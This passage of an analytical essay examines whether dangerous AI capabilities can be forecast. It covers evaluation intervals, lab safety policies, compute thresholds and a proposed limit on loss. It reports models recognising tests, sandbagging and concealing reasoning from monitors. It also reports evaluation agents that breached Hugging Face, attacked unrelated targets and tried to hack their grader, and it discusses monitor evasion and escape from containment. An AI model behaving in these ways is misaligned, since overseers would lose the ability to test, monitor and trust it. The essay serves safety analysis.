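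The two measures also gave different results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe worked well, but the model did no better than guessing when asked about the setting. A probe shows that the network contains information about the setting, not that the model uses it, so even a reliable scaling law for probe scores would not predict deceptive behaviour.

These results are stronger evidence against a universal law than evidence that awareness stops growing. Manek tested no model above 32 billion parameters and used a single set of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six newer open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, probes distinguished tests from ordinary use, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. The ability is common among open-weight models, but nobody has established how it changes with scale, and the models that matter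 most for safety are larger than any of these.

### Predicting rare failures before release

The best forecasts of behaviour concern a different kind of scale, the number of times people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model that behaves well on a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts will fail at least once over many more.

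*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* begins by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt might produce a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 and a harmful answer once. A tester who collected only one answer to it would probably record no failure, but the elicitation probability shows that the prompt carries some risk.

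Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest prompts, so the team needed to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that

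−ln p(n) = K · n^(−c)

where K and c are positive constants. On suitable logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The team fits it to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extends it to larger values of n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 exceeds a level of 0.01%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.1%. If p is this level, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast is as follows.

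| Number of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of a million prompts had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 63%.

The team tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more, though mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared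 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

They also tested the method on tendencies. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice, the average errors were 14 and 18 points. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

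This is good evidence that developers can predict some bad behaviour before anyone has seen it. But the model has to exist already, so the method can warn developers before release but not before training. Developers must also specify the behaviour and assume that the test prompts resemble those in real use. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break this assumption. It would also fail if a model detected tests and behaved better in them, because its elicitation probabilities would then be lower in testing than in use.

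### The case that hidden abilities are unlikely

One line of research suggests that people should worry less about what might be hidden in models. Havlík reports that Lu and colleagues (2024) examined language abilities that earlier studies had called emergent, and attributed them to in-context learning (here, learning from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues think that models finetuned to follow instructions probably also use in-context learning implicitly.

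If that is right, it suggests that a model that can do a task only when the prompt shows it how is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that nobody has asked for. An experiment by Elhady and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, gives some evidence that other abilities depend on in-context learning. When the researchers abruptly switched a model's training to a new language, in-context learning almost disappeared within 2,000 steps, which kept other abilities from developing.

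Havlík rejects the conclusion that such abilities are not really emergent. He argues that a network does nothing without an input, so it makes no sense to credit an ability to the prompt instead of the model. For safety, whether an ability is called emergent matters less than what users can get the model to do. If a few examples can bring out a dangerous ability, an attacker can supply them. Lu and colleagues' explanation would still help testers, who would know to include good examples before concluding that an ability was absent.

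The inference is weaker for reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes results from mid-2023 that convinced OpenAI it could scale up training in which pretrained models learn to form their own chains of thought. Such a model writes part of its own context, and it can break a task into steps and try several approaches without a user showing it how. In-context learning may still explain what it does, but the model is no longer limited to learning from the user's prompt.

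Agents weaken it further, because they read web pages, files and the results of their own actions. Any of these could contain examples or instructions that neither the developer nor the user chose. An agent could therefore show an ability in use that it did not show when tested with a plain prompt.

The inference also does not cover what a model tends to do. In Steinhardt's account, a model could deceive people without any hidden ability, by combining familiar skills such as persuasive writing and guessing what someone will check, once the combination earned more reward. Even if all of those skills came from in-context learning, we would not know how often the model would use them to mislead people.

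## Can evaluation make up for what forecasts miss?

Developers can find an ability they did not predict by testing each new model, and add safeguards when the results look worrying. Frequent tests can give months of warning of an ability that someone has named and can measure by degrees, so the third step of the argument against relying on forecasts, that safeguards added this way come too late, is too strong as a general claim. But the length of the warning depends on a forecast, and tests can miss an ability altogether. The leading companies have also moved away from testing at fixed intervals since 2023.

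### Intervals and safety margins

A test shows what a model can do now, but its developer may have a much stronger model by the time of the next test. Developers therefore need a maximum interval between tests and a safety margin, with the alarm set well below the dangerous level of ability. They can express both in effective compute. For example, they could test after every fourfold increase and set the alarm at the ability they expect from a sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous. If a model just avoids the alarm, its effective compute can increase fourfold before the next test and still be just under two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

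If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the warning lasts between

ln(M/I) / ln G and ln M / ln G years

where M is the margin and I is the interval. The shorter time applies when a model only just avoided the alarm at the previous test, and the longer one when a model has only just reached the alarm level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a year of progress in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so G is 9. At twice that rate of progress, G would be 81. The table shows the warning for a fourfold interval and a sixfold margin.

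| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time between tests | Shortest warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 1.1 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used this interval and margin, and also called for testing every three months to catch improvements from post-training. Google DeepMind and OpenAI set their own intervals, and all three companies later changed their rules.

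| Company | Early rule for testing | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training, with a sixfold margin (2023) | A risk report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of much more capable models (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase or three months of finetuning (2024) | Regular tests without a fixed interval (February 2025) |
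| OpenAI | Every twofold increase or major algorithmic advance (2023) | Automated tests that keep pace with model updates, plus less frequent in-depth ones (April 2025) |

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It dropped the sixfold margin at the same time, explaining that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". This supports the critics of forecasting. Testing with a margin still depends on a forecast, though a shorter-range one, because a developer has to predict how quickly ability will grow with compute to choose the margin.

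OpenAI adopted a growing set of automated tests in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because it no longer considered compute a good signal of when to test. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Testing only when compute doubles would miss such improvements. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again.

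Anthropic's present schedule has the opposite weakness, because it follows the calendar. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, but at 81-fold growth a year it increases ninefold in that time, more than the old margin allowed for. Anthropic also has to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra checks help only if the company notices that a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks.

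### How much warning does a test give?

A graded score can give earlier warning than a pass-or-fail result. In an example with invented numbers, a task has 32 equally hard steps, like the simplified version of AISI's network attack, and each fourfold increase in effective compute halves the chance of an error at each step. A model finishes the task only if it makes no errors.

| Relative effective compute | Error per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed | Chance of a success in 10 attempts |
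|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.4% | 5 | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 7% | 11 | 51% |
| 16 | 4% | 27% | 17 | 96% |
| 64 | 2% | 52% | 23 | Nearly 100% |

Suppose the developer needs stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in about half its attempts. If the developer also sets the test's threshold at that level, the first three models look safe, and the test gives no warning before the fourth, which is already dangerous.

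With a sixfold margin, the alarm goes off at a completion rate of about 20%. The third model triggers it, which leaves a fourfold increase in compute before the danger, or 7.6 months at ninefold annual growth. If the developer had instead tested a model just below 20%, the next test would have come about two months before the danger. Ten attempts are too few for this alarm, because a model that completes the task 20% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts.

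A developer can act sooner if it counts the steps each model completes before its first error. The first two models average 5 and 11 steps, which implies that the error rate has halved. If it keeps halving, the fourth model will be dangerous, and the developer has 15 months' warning at ninefold growth or nearly eight months' at 81-fold growth. The first model would probably have finished none of its ten attempts, so the developer could not have seen the trend from completion rates alone.

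This extra warning comes from extrapolating the score. If the error rate fell to a quarter with each fourfold increase, a model could go from just below the 20% alarm to the dangerous level between two tests, with about 2.5 times the compute. Unequal steps would also make the count misleading, as they probably did in AISI's simulation. With frequent tests, a developer doesn't have to extrapolate as far and can correct a bad forecast, but it still needs a forecast.

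Testing during a training run can also help. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the last fourfold increase in compute takes 75 days, which gives testers time to study a snapshot from day 25. But that snapshot has not been through post-training, so they may have to finetune it before they can judge what the finished model could do.

### Two alarms in 2026

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra served part of its purpose. In August, the model did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. By 1 September, further tests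 had convinced the company that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The tests caught the ability before release, but late by OpenAI's own standard, because its framework requires safeguards for Critical systems during development as well as at release. OpenAI partly made up for this by pausing some training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold.

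In the worked example, a developer that pauses when the alarm goes off has as long as it needs to build safeguards, whereas one that continues has only the time left before the dangerous level. Anthropic described the 2024 version of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, ended the automatic pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe (TuttoTech, *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza*, 2026). In the current version, Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises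 many people had relied on.

Ambiguous test results make stopping harder. TuttoTech also reports that, by Anthropic's account, the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made it difficult for the company to use its thresholds as clear red lines. One answer is to add safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, says several companies did this for biological weapons in 2025. This rule handles uncertainty well, but a company that follows it will sometimes add safeguards it did not need.

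Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, which it counts as met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In August 2026, the company published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on access to private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

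Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A document published a day earlier had judged, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. The newsletter Ghosts in the Machine reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company had also acknowledged, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

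If METR's suspicion is right, almost four months passed between the crossing of the threshold and the announcement. At 81-fold growth a year, effective compute could increase fourfold in that time, which was the full interval between evaluations under the old rule. The case is unusual because the threshold concerns a rate of progress, which takes time to measure. Anthropic has also revised its definition of the threshold twice since February and concedes that it has been difficult to apply.

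The choice of which models to measure also matters. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a one-time jump. The acceleration became clear once METR's data included unreleased models. Tests before release would therefore have come too late to show outsiders what was happening inside the company.

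### Abilities that nobody tests for

In both cases, the company had decided in advance what to look for. Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. The last covers energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit its models. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, even though Mythos Preview succeeded in AISI's network attack. Testers had examined that skill anyway, but the example shows that a company's thresholds can leave out the most worrying ability of the moment.

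One remedy is to search for risks without a fixed list. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included a continuing search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's change gives testers more freedom, but the thresholds still determine which capabilities the argument covers.

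Outside evaluators can look for dangers that a company's own staff did not consider. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can examine models before release, which would help detect accelerations that are not visible in public models.

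Even when outside evaluators have access, the public may not be able to check their findings. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and removed some of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help others accelerate AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

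Testers can't try every possible input. A hundred testers who each try a hundred prompts a day would need 100 days to match the million prompts that users might send in a single day. Monitoring after release finds some of the abilities that testers miss, but by then someone may already have used them to cause harm.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A model can have a dangerous ability and still fail the test for it if testers write poor prompts or give it too few tools. Kearns cites studies showing that even on ordinary benchmarks, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can drastically alter a model's score.

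Better techniques may also appear after the test. In their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods such as better prompting, tool use and programs that let a model work through many steps. They compared the methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The gain was more than fivefold for most methods and more than twentyfold for some. Where finetuning was necessary, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

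A gain of this size can use up a safety margin. The second model in the worked example has an error rate of 8% and finishes 7% of its attempts, well below the 20% alarm threshold. The example assumes that the error rate falls with the square root of effective compute, so later improvements would change the result as follows.

| Improvement after the test | Error per step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
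| None | 8% | 7% |
| Equivalent to 5 times the compute | 3.6% | 31% |
| Equivalent to 20 times the compute | 1.8% | 56% |

The same base model would go from apparently safe to dangerous, and no rule based on pretraining compute would call for a new test.

These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues drew them from published results instead of running their own experiments, and a method that helps greatly on one benchmark may do little on another. Several methods may also fix the same weakness, in which case their gains do not multiply. But newer evidence does not suggest that the problem has shrunk. Bengio and colleagues conclude that improvements come increasingly from post-training, including methods that let a model use more computing power to work out an answer. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are one example of how much a single test can understate a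 model's abilities.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for using 1% of training compute on elicitation, and the 2024 version instead required matching the effort that attackers would probably make. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on the model's ability, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Both companies can also retest a model when methods improve.

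Retesting works as long as the developer controls access to the model, since the developer can then restrict or withdraw it. Developers cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. A determined attacker may also have more time than the testers did, and nobody can test with a technique that does not exist yet. A developer that wants a safety margin for future techniques still has to forecast how much they will add to the model's capabilities.

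### Models that recognise a test

More frequent testing does not help if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. This adds to what the International AI Safety Report calls the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests and in the world.

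The gap affects abilities as well as behaviour. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for research rather than main categories of danger. AI Lab Watch worries that a model could undermine safeguards without anyone noticing, and that OpenAI has no real plan for this.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a more capable model may notice subtler differences between tests and real use. Testers can also examine the network's internals. Anthropic promises in its policy to conduct alignment assessments that use interpretability, with adversarial exercises to check whether its auditing methods work. Probes alone are not enough, because they can detect information in a network without showing whether the model uses it.

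Developers can also monitor what models do in real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of internal use, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Monitoring does not require developers to fool the model into thinking that a test is real. But a system that reviews logs can detect an action only after the model has taken it.

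The arguments in Anthropic's risk report also rely partly on extrapolation. The company cites its experience with earlier models as one reason to doubt that its models have severe hidden misalignment. It lists as limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes. If either were true, experience with earlier models would be a much weaker guide, and the tests might not reveal it.

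Tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic later found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A developer therefore has to contain a model before knowing what it can do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* began with containment in isolated environments during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model.

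### Compute thresholds in law

Governments must also decide which models need careful evaluation. They cannot test everything, so some laws set a threshold based on training compute. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

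A developer can calculate this figure before training starts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, mentions that leading models used around 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on that much data would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A regulator can use the threshold without forecasting which abilities the model will have, as long as it assumes that larger training runs are more likely to produce dangerous ones, including some that nobody foresaw.

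The choice of number is still a judgement about risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. A fixed number also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

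Caputo's main objection is that progress no longer comes mostly from pretraining. He argues that the law's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover the source of new abilities in reasoning models. He also expects more companies to produce advanced models, which would make it harder for regulators to know which ones to watch.

Part of this argument is out of date, because Caputo wrote in January 2025, when pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026. But the objection to the filter still holds. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and finetuned with another 1% has used 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. If the finetuning helps as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, the model could perform on some tasks like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Counting post-training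 compute therefore solves only part of the problem, and compute that a model uses while answering may not count as training at all.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only determines which developers must examine their models more closely. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has only done some extra testing. Overlooking a small model with a dangerous specialised skill is a more serious error, and the EU law provides for this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, evaluations can show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission must keep the criteria up to date. These measures require someone to suspect the model first. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because it gives regulators with few staff a definite place to start.

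## Does unpredictability justify a different approach?

If some dangerous abilities are impossible to forecast, and tests catch others late or not at all, developers need some protections that still work when a forecast is wrong, such as containing a model before testing it. They still need forecasts, because someone has to decide how strong the containment must be and where to set any limit on training. Whether wider safety margins and more frequent tests would be enough depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities can appear and whether developers will pause when one does.

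### Why act without a forecast?

The argument for protections that don't depend on forecasts is that some harms are irreversible, warning times can be short, and the test that reveals an ability may itself expose the world to it.

Irreversible harms are a problem because developers usually learn from their mistakes. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. Let q be the chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, H the harm that would follow, and r the share of that harm that a precaution would prevent. The precaution is worth its cost c if

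q · r · H > c

If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent half of a 1,000-unit harm, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that harm, q, is above 0.2%. Developers can apply this test without knowing which ability would cause the harm, so it covers abilities that nobody has thought of. But they need a rough estimate of q, because if it were 0.01%, the same precaution would cost 20 times its expected savings.

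When the precaution is a delay, people also have to learn something useful during it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

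Warnings will get shorter if AI systems speed up AI research. If progress is twice as fast, the same test interval and margin provide half the warning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring as well, but he doubts that this help will come fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that testing can expose the world to a dangerous ability. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Such exposure can happen whenever containment is based on a forecast that underestimates what the agents can do, even if a better forecast was possible.

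### What the protections would involve

Developers can respond by containing each new model more strictly than they think necessary and relaxing the restrictions as results come in. This reduces their reliance on forecasts without removing it. A software sandbox that held the last model may not hold the next, so its designers have to guess how good the next one will be at breaking out. Running the model on a computer with no network connection relies less on that guess, but it rules out many useful tests, since a model that can't reach other systems can't show how it would behave on them.

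Safety cases could apply a similar rule to training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that these structured arguments come from safety-critical industries, where they support decisions to put a system into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, which it defines to include design, training and finetuning. A developer would then have to argue that continuing a training run is acceptably safe before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

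A developer could make its safety case in stages. For example, suppose a 100-day training run will use ten times as much compute as the developer's previous model, at constant speed and with unchanged methods. The new model passes the old one's compute on day 10, then reaches twice that amount on day 20, four times on day 40 and eight times on day 80. Reviewers could require a new safety case at each of these points and stop the run if they rejected it.

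How much a safety case relies on forecasts depends on the argument it uses. An argument that the next stage will not make the model capable of serious harm is a forecast, so it fails if the forecast is wrong. An argument that the model could not escape, or that monitors would catch it trying, is more reliable when the model's abilities are unknown. But both of these arguments weaken as the model becomes more capable, so reviewers still need some estimate of how capable it might become before the next check.

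Early safety cases will probably be poor. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that some industries, such as nuclear power, routinely carry out extensive risk assessments, but that research on AI risk could take decades to reach that standard. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments now and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. This is a sensible way to improve rules when mistakes are small, but it is less reassuring for irreversible harms, because the first serious mistake may leave no chance to revise the commitments.

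### The case against

Most abilities have arrived gradually enough for people to respond to weak versions first. The Hugging Face attack can be read as an example. Amodei acknowledges that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, yet it helped persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to let in outside evaluators. On this view, elaborate precautions against imagined dangers are unnecessary.

Amodei replies that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He may be right, but the claim that capabilities are unpredictable doesn't support this forecast. A better reply is that we can't learn much about rare exceptions from a record of mostly gradual change. If one exception could do irreversible damage, precautions can be worthwhile even when 99 out of 100 abilities emerge with plenty of warning.

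Another objection is that precaution without a forecast would rule out every larger model, however well the previous ones had behaved. If the possibility of a catastrophic ability that nobody can foresee is reason enough not to train a model, developers should not have trained GPT-2. The same reasoning also counts against stopping, since a developer that stops might fail to build a defence that people later need. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

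This objection defeats a rule that requires proof that no danger exists. It has less force against a rule that lets developers continue once they can contain and monitor what they build, because people can partly check whether developers have met that condition. Developers also usually have options between continuing at full speed and stopping permanently. Containment, for instance, may delay a release by weeks without preventing it.

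Delay also deprives people of benefits that nobody can foresee. Models that unexpectedly become good at hacking may also unexpectedly become good at medicine. Amodei, who wants to slow development, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Defenders of precaution can answer that a three-month delay only postpones a cure, while an irreversible catastrophe is permanent, but the loss is also permanent for patients who die in those three months. These deaths belong in c, the cost of the precaution, so c is about as hard to estimate as the harm. This uncertainty favours short delays with a definite purpose over indefinite ones.

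### Protecting society instead of limiting models

The strongest alternative, usually called resilience, is to make society harder to damage, on the assumption that models will surprise people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Companies would fix flaws in important software, hospitals would keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, and laboratories would check orders for dangerous genetic material.

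Such defences don't depend on forecasts, because they work no matter which model an attacker uses or who built it. A limit on training protects people only from developers who obey it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei's proposals, he estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If only American companies obeyed a limit, it would therefore delay a dangerous ability by about that long.

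But resilience also takes time, and it often requires knowing what to defend against. A vaccine helps against one disease, for example, though offline backups help against almost any attack on a computer network. Pachocki thinks there is only a short time in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Noahpinion, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, suggests that slower development could allow time for measures such as better security around biological laboratories. A delay of 6 to 12 months would be much more useful if people used it to build defences like these.

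Society's defences also do little about a misaligned model inside the company developing it. Such a model might sabotage safety research or tamper with its successor without attacking any hospital or power station. So although resilience is a good reason to spend less effort perfecting limits on models, particularly for abilities that will soon be available from many developers, it doesn't replace containment and monitoring during development.

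### A limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal for shared limits combines the two approaches by using loss, which developers can forecast, to restrict abilities that they can't. A developer can predict the loss of a planned training run and measure it as the run proceeds, so it knows when it is about to reach the limit, even if it doesn't know what a model past the limit could do. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss also covers improvements in pretraining methods.

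A simple model shows how this could ration surprises. Suppose that dangerous abilities nobody has foreseen lie at random along the scale of loss, with an average of one for each fall of 0.10 (an invented rate). The chance of meeting at least one of them as the loss falls by d is

1 − e^(−d/0.10)

The chance is 45% for a step of 0.06 and 18% for a step of 0.02. Three steps of 0.02 lead past the same abilities as one step of 0.06, so smaller steps help only if researchers learn something between them. Otherwise, the limit only delays the danger. The steps should also shrink as loss nears its floor, where Pachocki expects larger leaps in ability.

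Pachocki's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects new capabilities, is an extrapolation and not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt. PYMNTS notes that he also set no date.

A loss limit avoids forecasting only if it is set at the loss of models that researchers have already studied thoroughly. If they had studied models with a loss of 0.76 and the limit were 0.70, developers would be assuming that nothing unmanageable appears between those two losses. Even with a limit of 0.76, post-training could still produce surprises.

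### What would count as good enough monitoring?

The milestone is also undefined. Pachocki gives one example, a successor to current chain-of-thought monitoring. In current monitoring, a person or another AI system reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. If developers reward only the result of the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in what it writes.

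In "An Alien Mind", Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Business Standard cites an Axios report in which unnamed sources claimed that some advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations.

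A measurable milestone would be a much clearer standard than a general promise to improve monitoring. For example, researchers could deliberately train models to misbehave in various ways and check how many cases a new monitor catches. If it catches all of 300 independent cases, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases of that kind.

But the researchers would be testing the monitor on models with losses at or above the limit, then using it on models with lower losses, which may have new ways to evade it. Pachocki's remark about pretraining makes this a practical concern, since the improvement in loss that the milestone permits could itself weaken the monitor. The milestone therefore requires researchers to forecast how well monitoring will carry over to stronger models. That may be easier than predicting every new ability, and small steps would make it easier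 still, because researchers could retest the monitor after each one.

### Who would check the loss?

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not name anyone to verify that developers have met the milestone. Someone would also have to check the losses, and would need access to the models and a test text that no developer had used in training.

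It would also have to deal with a weakness of perplexity that *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the more accurate of two models can have the worse score. The table gives an invented example in which each model repeatedly chooses between two options.

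| Model | Correct choices | Probability given to its choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| B, with its confidence corrected | 85% | 85% | 0.42 |

Model B is right more often than model A, but it would count as less advanced under a limit on loss because it is overconfident when it is wrong. A developer could therefore train past the limit by making its model overconfident. A verifier with access to the model could correct for this by rescaling the model's probabilities, as in the last row, but a verifier that received only a number from the developer could not.

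This is probably the objection from Google DeepMind researchers that PYMNTS reported. The paper came out in January 2026, ten months before Pachocki's proposal, so it is a criticism of the metric, not a response to the plan.

### How people responded

Direct responses were mostly favourable but committed no company to a particular limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field could agree on common limits and wanted to discuss perplexity as part of the standards that companies had promised under the White House accord. His colleague Boaz Barak summarised the concern behind the proposal by saying that better models help people find ways to make still better ones, and that companies should not race through this cycle to the point where they can't monitor, align and control their models.

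Of the outsiders thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave the strongest support for using perplexity to set limits, calling it a natural metric for doing so in many possible schemes for slowing development. Mustafa Suleyman promised that Microsoft would share its pretraining progress on a common test, which supports the transparency half of the plan, but he did not say whether Microsoft would stop at a limit. He also called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text a special case, so other companies would need a different text.

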